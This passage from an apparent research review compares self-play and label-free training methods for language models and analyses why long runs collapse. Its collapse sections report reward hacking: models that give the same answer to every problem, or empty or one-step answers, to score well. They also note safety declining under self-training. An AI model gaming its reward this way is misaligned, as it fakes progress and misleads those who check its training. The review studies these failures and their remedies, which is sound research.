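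Learning to propose better tasks contributed little. When the researchers trained only the solver and just prompted the proposer, the plain 7B model still scored 45.4, keeping 5.6 of its 7.0-point gain. Showing the proposer its earlier tasks and asking for different ones mattered more, since the score fell to 43.8 without that step. Most of the plain model's improvement was in mathematics, where it gained 10.9 points, compared with 3.2 in coding. Qwen2.5 models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. The ablation didn't test random rewards, so we can't tell how much of the mathematics gain required correct ones.

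*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaced written tasks with three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker) and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and each side's moves create the problems the other has to solve. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

Some roles are easier than others, so the researchers subtract the average reward for that role in that game from each reward. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages +0.4, a win counts as +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped reasoning before their moves once training reached about 200 steps.

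Over 400 steps of self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5, and Qwen3-8B-Base's rose from 39.5 to 49.6. Fine-tuning the 4B model on 25,000 games played by copies of Qwen3-32B raised its score to only 39.7. This compares self-play with training on a stronger model's data, not with training on human-curated data.

Liu and colleagues argue that games teach habits that help in mathematics, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. But training on Kuhn poker alone produced nearly the full gain, raising the 4B model's score to 43.4, and such a small game seems unlikely to have taught much mathematics. More likely, practice at reasoning brought out abilities the model already had from pre-training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, gained only 2.0 points, which fits this explanation.

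Self-play also suits software bugs, because one copy of a model can introduce a bug, another can repair it, and the program's tests can check the repair. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) note in *J-Zero* that Wei and colleagues have extended Absolute Zero's kind of feedback to software engineering. However, a repair can pass all the tests and still break something they don't cover.

### Questions with answers in documents

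Documents can supply facts about the world, which interpreters and games can't check. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which adds human examples to R-Zero, includes SPICE among its baselines. In SPICE, the proposer writes questions and answers from a large collection of documents. The solver has to answer without the source text, so a question can be easy to write and mark but hard to answer.

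Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, gave both roles a search engine for English Wikipedia. The proposer starts from a passage, can search for related ones, and writes a question that takes one to four steps to answer. "In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" takes two, since the solver must first find the architect. If $k$ of $n$ attempts match the proposer's answer, and $k$ is neither 0 nor $n$, the proposer gets

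$$\frac{n-k}{n-1},$$

plus a reward for correct format. With five attempts, one match earns 1 and four matches earn 0.25.

Training the proposer with ordinary GRPO would take a lot of compute, because each prompt needs several candidate questions and each question needs several attempts. Four questions with four attempts each would take 20 runs of the model per prompt. Yue and colleagues instead have the proposer write one question per prompt and compare its reward with the rewards of other questions that take the same number of steps. With five attempts at each question, this takes six runs per prompt.

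Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were tested on seven question sets, and only answers that exactly matched the key were counted as correct. Search-R1, the supervised counterpart, was trained on human-curated questions and answers with the same search engine.

| Model | No search, untrained | Simple retrieval, untrained | Dr. Zero | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 13.4% | 27.0% | 32.6% | 32.7% |
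| 7B | 18.1% | 30.4% | 37.2% | 38.4% |

Dr. Zero recovered 99% of the supervised gain over the score without search for the 3B model and 94% for the 7B model. For the gain over the score with simple retrieval, the shares were 98% and 85%. These shares are based on average scores. On the individual question sets, the 3B model beat Search-R1 on all three that had one-step questions but lost on all four that needed several steps.

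Later rounds added little or nothing. The 3B model scored 30.4%, 31.9% and 32.6% over three rounds, and the 7B model scored 36.6%, 37.2% and 36.0%. The 7B result in the table is from the second round, and choosing that round required labelled questions.

Documents are a weaker check than a program because the proposer can misread a Wikipedia article that contains the right answer, and its own answer becomes the answer key. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong or ambiguous answers get through. Access to a source doesn't fully explain the results, however. When they gave R-Zero the same search engine, the 3B model reached only 25.6%.

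### R-Zero: answers chosen by vote

R-Zero uses neither an interpreter nor documents. In each round, it first trains the proposer, which then writes 8,000 mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. R-Zero keeps a question in the training set only if three to seven of the ten answers match the label. The proposer loses reward for writing questions similar to others in the same batch.

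R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on math12k, a public set of labelled mathematics problems. This supervised model averaged 49.0 in one set of results, but averaging the scores on individual tests gives 50.6 for the supervised model and 49.9 for R-Zero. R-Zero therefore achieved between 92% and 101% of the supervised gain in mathematics. On three broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, it achieved 84% of the supervised gain, raising the average from 26.3 to 31.2, while the supervised model reached 32.1.

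Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, at least for the 4B model. Questions from an untrained proposer produced a third of the 4B model's mathematics gain and two thirds of Qwen3-8B-Base's.

All three models eventually got worse, though the larger ones improved for more rounds first. The 4B model improved for three rounds and fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The 1.7B model stopped improving after two rounds and the 0.6B model after one.

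Huang and colleagues checked the labels by comparing the majority answers with GPT-4o's on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. Agreement fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. They treated GPT-4o as always right, so its mistakes make these figures uncertain, and it may have made more mistakes on later questions. The questions did get harder, with the first-round solver's score falling from 59% on the first set to 47% on the third.

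The decline follows from R-Zero's design. The proposer gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers match the majority answer, which is also when a majority vote is least reliable. The filter removes the worst cases, and without it the 4B model's score on the broader tests fell to 26.7, barely above its starting score. But a stricter filter would also remove difficult questions that the solver could learn from. An interpreter avoids this trade-off because its output is correct however difficult the program is for the solver.

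### Self-play on open-ended tasks

Majority voting doesn't work for choosing the best letter or story because two good ones rarely match. Language Self-Play, which Kuba and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a fixed judge to score the answers. According to Chu and colleagues, the solver in this method can stop improving once the judge no longer distinguishes between its answers.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, used hints instead of a judge. The proposer writes a question $q$ and a hint $h$, and the solver first answers without the hint. The proposer's main reward is the average change in the log probability of that answer's $T$ tokens when the hint is added:

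$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\big].$$

A $\delta$ of 0.05, roughly the average in the training data, means that the hint makes a typical token about 5% less probable. The solver then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the second answer when it is given only the question.

The reward shows that a hint changed the solver's answer, but not whether the new answer is better, so a misleading hint could also earn a high $\delta$. Huang and colleagues discard the half of the pairs with the highest $\delta$, partly because the hints in those pairs may give the answer away. This removes much of what the proposer's reward encourages. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the hinted answer is usually the better one.

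After two rounds of G-Zero, the average of seven scores rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven scores come from a single test of instruction following. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended answers, Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, but Qwen's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. Qwen's largest gain was on AIME 2025, where its score rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. R-Zero lowered both models' averages across the seven scores, although it raised Qwen's mathematics scores more than G-Zero did.

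In J-Zero, the judge that scores the solver's answers is also trained. Training it on its own verdicts could reinforce its biases, so Chu and colleagues used two kinds of pairs in which one answer should be better. In the first, the solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver is trained to answer tasks. In the second, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

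They checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 88% of cases in the first round and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of cases at first, and in fewer than half for the first three rounds, so most of those labels were wrong. From the fourth round it usually preferred the assembled answer, eventually in 70–80% of cases.

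The results for Qwen3-4B-Base include a version with a frozen judge:

| Method | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second round, and the version with a frozen judge levelled off after about three. The 8B model's scores rose similarly, from 50.7 to 58.6 on checkable tests and from 13.2 to 23.4 on open-ended ones.

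J-Zero's judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a finished reward model trained on preference data curated with the help of people and AI. With this judge frozen, J-Zero still achieved most of its gain (82% on checkable tests and 60% on open-ended ones). Training the judge clearly helped, particularly in later rounds. G-Zero and R-Zero had no outside judge, so J-Zero's lead over them is weak evidence about self-play without outside help. Neither the G-Zero nor the J-Zero results include a model trained on human-curated data, so we can't calculate how much of the gain from such data either method recovers.

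### The argument about learnable information

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for why self-play stops working. They argue that a loop can keep producing new tasks that contain nothing new to learn, and that progress lasts only if the learnable information in the tasks keeps increasing.

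Their definition depends on the learner. Take some data $X$ and all the models $P$ that fit within a given size and amount of computation. The best one minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the model's description and the second term measures how unpredictable the data remains. The learnable information is the value of $|P|$ for the best model. A long string of sevens contains little of it, because a very short rule predicts the string. Random digits also contain little, because no rule helps. Data with a complicated pattern contains more, provided the learner is capable enough to find the pattern.

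To estimate this quantity, Liu and colleagues train a model on the data and subtract its loss on each token after training from its loss before it learned from that token. If the loss falls from 3 bits to 1, the token contributes 2 bits. Tokens that the model already predicted well or never learns to predict contribute almost nothing.

A closed loop can produce learnable information by applying computation to information already in the model, even though the data-processing inequality still holds. Liu and colleagues suggest three ways to sustain this: update the proposer and verifier as the solver improves, give the model more capacity or reasoning time, and have it find outside information suited to its current level.

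In small experiments with Absolute Zero's three kinds of task, tasks that required writing a program contained the most learnable information. Stronger task-writing models also produced tasks with more learnable information. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, and the model solving the tasks eventually got worse.

The basic claim is almost true by definition, since a model can't improve from data that contains nothing more it can learn. The experiments don't test whether the measure can predict when a particular run will stop improving, or whether raising it makes gains last longer, either of which would make it more useful. Liu and colleagues say that the measure is new and not yet widely validated, and that some learnable patterns may be irrelevant to the task. For example, a proposer that wrote programs in an elaborate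 but pointless style could score well. J-Zero gives some support to the advice to keep updating the verifier, although its model stayed the same size and received no new documents.

### What "zero data" leaves out

Absolute Zero, R-Zero, G-Zero and J-Zero all use the phrase "zero data" in their titles. They mean that nobody collected questions or answers for this stage of training. All of them still start with a model that learned from human text, and people wrote the prompts and designed the rewards. They also needed other things:

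| System | Starting models | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models | Python interpreter, three task types, one example program |
| SPIRAL | Base and instruction-tuned models | Software and rules for three games |
| SPICE | Qwen3 base models (as a baseline) | Large collection of documents |
| Dr. Zero | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 | Wikipedia, search engine, chosen mix of question types |
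| R-Zero | Qwen3 and Llama-derived base models | Choice of mathematics as the subject, rules for comparing answers |
| Language Self-Play | Not compared here | Fixed judge |
| G-Zero | Qwen3 base and instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 | List of suggested task types, filters for bad answers |
| J-Zero | Qwen3 base models | Reward model trained on curated preferences |

Some of this help is minor. Absolute Zero's example program only returned its input, and Zhao and colleagues report that the model could have started without it. G-Zero's prompt has more influence because it instructs the proposer to write mostly about things like emails, advice and stories, and to keep mathematics, logic and reasoning to about one request in six at most. J-Zero's reward model is the clearest exception to "zero data" because it adds preferences that the model being trained did not produce. Yue and colleagues use the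 phrase "without Training Data" in the title of their Dr. Zero paper, but they describe the method more accurately as learning "without curated QA training data".

R-Zero comes closest to a closed loop during training, but its developers used labelled tests to find that the 4B model was best after three rounds. Chu and colleagues also stopped running each method when its benchmark scores began to fall.

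### How the three kinds of checker compare

Programs and game rules have the clearest advantage as checkers in long runs, because their verdicts stay correct as tasks get harder. Documents can supply facts the model doesn't know, but the proposer may misread them. A model that checks its own work can cover more subjects, but its labels are least reliable on the difficult questions that self-play is meant to produce.

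The scores can't show how much these differences matter. SPIRAL, R-Zero and J-Zero all used Qwen3-4B-Base, but its starting average was 34.0, 42.6 and 44.9 respectively because each study chose different benchmarks. Absolute Zero's main runs used Qwen2.5, and Dr. Zero used instruction-tuned models on factual questions. Rounds also vary in length. J-Zero's ten rounds contained 150 solver updates in total, fewer than SPIRAL's 400 training steps, so its steady gains over ten rounds don't show that it keeps improving for longer than training on games does.

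Huang and colleagues compared R-Zero with Absolute Zero from the same starting models. In mathematics, R-Zero led by 49.9 to 46.4 with Qwen3-4B-Base and by 53.7 to 52.7 with Qwen3-8B-Base. Mathematics tests suit R-Zero, which practised on mathematics questions, while Absolute Zero practised on programs. On broader tests, each method led with one of the two Llama-derived models. For a few rounds, labelling answers by majority vote can therefore give results comparable to using an interpreter, even though some of the labels are wrong. For factual questions, the best evidence favours using documents, since Dr. Zero beat R-Zero by seven points with the same model and search engine.

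The groups can't be ranked by the share of the supervised gain they recovered either, because their supervised runs used different training sets. Absolute Zero recovered 80% of the gain of a model trained on 57,000 problems, while R-Zero recovered at least 92% of the gain in mathematics of a model trained on the smaller math12k set.

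## Long training runs: drift, reward hacking and collapse

R-Zero's solver got worse after a few rounds as the questions became harder and its majority votes less accurate. In majority-vote training on a fixed set of human-written problems, the questions don't get harder, but the training still usually fails if it runs long enough.

### One answer to every problem

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 answers to each problem. They trained it on either 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems. In both cases, its best scores on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC mathematics competitions matched those of a model trained with the answer key.

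On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, the self-trained model's score roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the supervised model kept improving. The self-trained model's peak score was 75% of the supervised model's final score, but its gain from the start of training to that peak was only about 60% of the supervised model's gain.

After the fall, the model answered almost any problem with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer. The majority-vote reward depends only on whether answers to the same problem agree, so a model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving at what it was meant to measure. It is also an extreme case of collapse, the late stage of training in which the self-assigned reward stays high while accuracy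 or variety falls sharply. Training on MATH ended the same way after more than two epochs (passes through the data).

### Settings that delay collapse

He et al. looked for settings that would prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, using votes among eight answers per problem in place of true labels. At first the model matched or beat one trained with true labels on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Then its answers kept growing more uniform while its test scores fell. They varied the randomness of sampling, the number of answers per vote, the number of problems per update and the KL penalty, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable choices combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four epochs.

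The settings did affect how soon the model collapsed. In each step the model answered 64 problems, and the training program could use these answers for one large update or many small ones. With one problem per update, the model collapsed within 20 steps. According to He and colleagues, this happened because the rewards were stale, as later updates relied on votes by an older version of the model. A single update on all 64 problems was the most stable.

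The model collapsed sooner when more answers were used in each vote. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for the whole epoch of about 270 steps with eight or fewer. A larger vote is less noisy, but it also pushes the model harder towards the majority answer. Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, where accuracy was steadier with 64 answers than with 16. Both results may be right for their own conditions, since AMC is a very small set and Wang and colleagues' model had already learned to follow instructions.

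The starting model mattered at least as much as the settings. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while more than 80% of the rewards for a 1.5B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were still correct at the end of the run. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before the smaller 1.7B version, whereas in R-Zero the larger models improved for longer.

### How each reward fails

He and colleagues also compared five intrinsic rewards on the same model and data. Accuracy declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, and neither collapsed within one epoch. Self-certainty was barely affected by changes in settings, but it brought smaller gains.

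A reward equal to the probability of the whole text made answers very short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition. If a 100-token answer has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.02 each lowers the average to 0.26 without improving the answer. EM-RL's reward sums over tokens, so it would not favour this padding.

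The researchers trained separate copies of the model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one problem each, for 100 epochs, rewarding the average log probability of the answer's tokens. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, whether it was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. This fits the convergence theorem, although the theorem covers majority voting, not the reward used here.

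### Small and large training sets

Training on few problems prevented collapse, at least for 600 steps. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, using 32 problems in each step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, and the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. Repeating problems can't have caused the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

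The model also changed less when trained on a small set of problems. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half as much as with 512 problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to a problem every time, so all the advantages are zero and training on that problem stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the answers still differ.

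In a harsher test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong. The model became consistent in its wrong answers, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. Qwen models can also gain from deliberately wrong rewards, so this model may have learned nothing from the votes. Still, the result shows that training on 32 wrong labels need not ruin a model's other abilities.

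A small training set does not protect accuracy on the training problems themselves. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where nearly all of its majority answers were wrong. Agreement among the model's answers approached 100%, and accuracy on those problems fell to zero. Adapting a model to a short exam in this way can eliminate whatever accuracy it had on that exam.

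### Why more problems can make collapse worse

The convergence theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on the weights that all problems share.

In Ding's simplest model there are $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The model answers plus to problem $i$ with probability $p_i=\sigma(z_i)$, where

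$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

The number $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone. The number $v$ affects every problem, as a general preference for some answer or format would, and the coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly. With votes among three answers, the average push on a problem is

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

which always points towards the answer the model already prefers. With a learning rate $\eta$ and training on all problems equally often, each $z_i$ changes at the rate

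$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term makes the model surer of its own answer to that problem. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves all problems in the same direction and doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to it.

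If half of the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, their pushes on $v$ cancel. Random sampling soon creates a slight imbalance, say towards plus. While the model is uncertain, with $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79, this makes the plus problems push harder and the minus problems push less, so the imbalance grows. Once the model is confident about the individual problems, the imbalance shrinks instead. With more problems, the model takes longer to become confident, which leaves more time for the shared push to reverse the weaker side. The critical number of problems is approximately

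$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the first random imbalance, $a$ is the initial confidence (the size of $z$ at the start), and $F^\star\approx0.096$ is the largest value of $F$.

In Ding's simulations, collapse set in when the amplification $\lambda^2N\ln[F^\star/F(a)]$ reached about 2.6, and this number can replace $\ln(1/\delta)$. An initial confidence of $a=0.5$ corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for the preferred answer and gives $\ln[F^\star/F(a)]\approx0.514$. With a coupling of 0.1,

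$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{0.01\times0.514}\approx 500.$$

A direct simulation of this case gave 536 problems. This is close to the range in which He and colleagues saw collapse begin, but it is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose the coupling for the example rather than measuring it in a language model. A coupling of 0.05 would give about 2,000 problems, and a coupling of 0.2 would give about 130.

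Ding's tests on a small Transformer, the kind of network that language models use, are better evidence. The network read six digits and had to decide whether the first three had the larger sum. After brief supervised training, Ding trained it further by majority vote. Collapse was more common when there were more problems and when the network started out less confident. When Ding changed the output so that no shared term could shift all answers in the same direction, no run collapsed. Adding a shared bias brought collapse back.

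The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Predictions based on measurements of the starting network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. According to the theory, one network had almost no risk of collapse, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The predictions failed partly because the couplings change during training. Ding did not test any pretrained language models. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which also analyses reward errors shared across a batch, describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

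### Hacking of learned reward models

Outside supervision doesn't always prevent hacking. Language models also learn to exploit learned reward models, which researchers call reward-model overoptimisation.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compared two models that score every step of a solution. Both started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and used the solutions in PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of labelled reasoning steps. One learned from the human labels. The other never saw them and learned to place the first mistake where Qwen's own probabilities made it most plausible, judging several solutions together. The researchers then used each one, frozen, as the reward for training smaller models for up to 532 steps:

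| Model in training | Reward model with human labels | Unsupervised reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked within 50 steps | No hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred steps | No hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked around step 30 | Hacked around step 100 |

The models also hacked the two rewards differently. With the human-labelled reward model, they learned to give empty or nearly empty answers, which scored about 0.65. With the unsupervised one, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct step and stop. When asked to solve $|2n-7|=3$, it wrote only the equations $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$ and scored 0.99. The reward was close to the score of the lowest-scoring step, so stopping early avoided the risk that a later step would lower it.

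To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues used ordinary supervised training to build another reward model from the unsupervised one's labels. Empty answers were no longer rewarded, and the language model learned to put its whole solution in a single step. The difference therefore seems to come more from the pattern of the labels than from the training method. Checking answers against the key on 10% of the problems did not stop the language model from hacking the human-labelled reward model. By contrast, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* that checkable answers helped stabilise rewards from a separate judge.

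Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three mathematics tests after training with the unsupervised reward model, and 43.2% after training with the answer key alone. But the reward model relies on an already trained 14B model, which is outside supervision for a 1.5B model, so the study doesn't show that a model can safely reward itself. It does show that human step labels don't guarantee a robust reward.

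### Self-checking on Countdown

He and colleagues addressed that question more directly with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 17 from 2, 5 and 7 with $2\times5+7$. Finding an expression can be hard, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and rewarded each expression that the model itself judged correct. They call this an external reward because checking is easier than solving, although no program checked the expressions.

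The accuracy of the rewards dipped around step 200, as the model began to exploit flaws in its own checking, then recovered and settled above 0.5. Meanwhile, the share of correct expressions kept rising. A reward this inaccurate can still be useful if, on average, it scores right answers higher than wrong ones. Suppose 40% of the expressions are right, and the model approves 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Only 54% of its verdicts are correct, but a right expression earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.7.

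An already post-trained version of the 1.7B model rose from above 60% to more than 80% and succeeded with both checking prompts the researchers tried, while the base version succeeded with only one. Self-checking clearly beat a reward for high-probability text, but that reward was a weak baseline and had also led to repetition on mathematics problems. Most subjects also lack such an easy check.

### Loss of variety and safety

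Sharpening reduces variety. He and colleagues found that randomness in the model's output fell faster with majority voting than with true labels. In collapse, the model also stops giving different answers to different problems. Randomness in the text can hide this. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, the model produced nearly random tokens before a fixed answer.

Self-training may also weaken a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues recorded worrying reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B during Absolute Zero training, but a few examples can't show whether the training made such reasoning more common. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compares models' safety before and after self-training. Safety declined in every model that trained on data it had generated, and kept declining as self-training continued.

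*SEABench* (2026) argues that this before-and-after comparison doesn't show that self-training caused the decline in safety, since chance or other factors could also be responsible. A better test would train another copy of the model for just as long with true labels. If its safety declined equally, the cause would be further training in general. *SEABench* doesn't show whether self-training is the cause either, because it studies agents that rewrite their memory and tools but not their weights.

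### Warning signs that need no labels

Several measurements can reveal collapse without an answer key. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped when accuracy fell. Answers became much shorter when models hacked the process reward models. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the number of different final answers in each training batch dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed.

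The last sign is the most specific. High agreement on each problem can be harmless, as it was when He and colleagues trained on 32 problems, but a batch of unrelated mathematics problems should have many different answers. Counting the different answers is less useful for yes-or-no questions. All these signs appeared at the same time as the collapse, so a developer who relied on them would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint. A slow decline might not trigger any of them.

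He and colleagues also use how quickly models collapse to choose a starting model. Their "Model Collapse Step" is the first step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are correct. Giving no reward to a wrong answer outside the majority counts as correct, so the figure can fall this low only when nearly all answers match the majority and are wrong. With settings that hasten collapse, seven models reached this point after 14 to 195 steps. Models that took longer to reach it generally gained more from supervised training.

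The test took 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for supervised training. He et al. say it needs no labels, but the test is defined by comparing rewards with true answers. A developer without labels would have to use a substitute, such as the number of different answers, and He et al. did not evaluate one.

### Remedies and their measured effects

| Remedy | Measured effect | Labels needed |
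|---|---|---|
| KL penalty of 0.005 (He and colleagues) | Delayed collapse by about 40 steps | None |
| At most 128 problems (He and colleagues) | No collapse in 600 steps | None |
| Votes by a frozen starting model (Shafayat and colleagues) | Stable training, with accuracy similar to that from live votes | None |
| Easiest third of DAPO (Shafayat and colleagues) | No hacking in three epochs, with scores close to training on all of DAPO with true labels | None if agreement measures difficulty |
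| No training on the final answer's tokens (Ye and colleagues) | No collapse, and 91–97% of the supervised gain | None for training |
| Bonus for a balance of answers (Ding) | No single answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance | None |
| Early stopping (Shafayat and colleagues) | Near-best scores on all the tests | About 170 problems |

The formula for the majority-vote optimum suggests why the KL penalty did so little. With a fixed reference model, the odds of the majority answer can grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.005$ this is $e^{200}$, effectively no limit. Keeping an answer that starts at 40% from rising above 90% would require a $\beta$ of about 0.38, but a penalty that strong would also limit the gains on problems where the majority is right. He et al. give a different explanation, that the reward and the penalty conflict and make training more erratic.

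Frozen votes work better because the labels differ from problem to problem, so giving the same answer every time no longer earns the full reward. But frozen votes can't improve as the model does, which may be why J-Zero levelled off early with a frozen judge. Freezing doesn't always prevent collapse, though. Accuracy also fell to zero in the run where He and colleagues reused one set of votes.

Ye and colleagues left the tokens of the final answer out of each update, so that training could not directly make a popular answer more probable. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with the share of samples that gave the same answer, and enlarged the vote with short extra answers that the model gave after comparing pairs of its solutions. After training on 7,500 MATH problems, the average scores on nine tests of mathematics, code, instruction following and knowledge were:

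| Model | Start | Majority vote | Answer tokens left out | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The method recovered 97%, 91% and 95% of the gain from training on true labels. The Llama figure is the least certain because that model's gain from true labels was only 3.5 points. Where majority voting collapsed, its score comes from the checkpoint that did best on a labelled validation set, so it would fall further behind without labels. Leaving out the final answer doesn't rule out collapse in longer runs, because a solution often states the answer earlier, where training can still reinforce it.

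Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but it requires some true labels. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and kept the checkpoint that scored best on them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so this checkpoint was close to the best on the others.

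## Experiments that keep a small amount of outside supervision

Early stopping uses a small set of labelled problems that never enter training. Other methods let models generate most of the training data but add a little human work, or some answers from a stronger model, to the training. Their results depend on how much outside supervision they keep and what they use it for.

### Human examples in self-play

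R-Zero's proposer writes questions without seeing any written by humans. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes R-Few, which adds examples from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. R-Few uses a random 1% or 5% of the collection, about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. The proposer sees up to five of these examples each time it writes a question, and the solver trains on the examples together with the proposer's questions.

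On nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 41.9 to 48.2. R-Few reached 49.9 with 1% of the examples and 50.7 with 5%. The first 2,300 examples added 1.7 points to R-Zero's score, and the next 9,300 added 0.8. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the same two increases in examples added 1.4 and 1.6 points, taking the score to 56.7.

The supervised counterpart, General-Reasoner, trained on all of WebInstruct and scored 54.3 with the 4B model and 56.0 with the 8B. R-Few's lead with the 8B model comes from one mathematics competition, AMC, where it scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner scored 64.8. Without AMC, General-Reasoner is ahead by 0.1 points. The two systems also used different training methods, so the comparison isn't exact.

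More seriously, no run trained the solver on the 11,600 human examples alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce large gains with fewer labelled problems, so the examples might account for much of R-Few's improvement without any self-play. The runs also never used the examples only for writing questions or only for training the solver. SPICE, whose proposer reads documents instead of human questions, scored 51.4 with the 4B model, slightly more than R-Few with 5% of the examples.

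R-Few's human examples kept the proposer's questions from deteriorating. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in the wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It rose again later, but only because the questions had become extremely long. R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety while getting harder. Developers also have some control over what improves through their choice of examples, since examples from one subject mostly improved scores in that subject.

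### Human labels for doubtful comparisons

When a model labels preference data, people can concentrate on the labels that are probably wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find them:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair, and a reward model trains on its choices.
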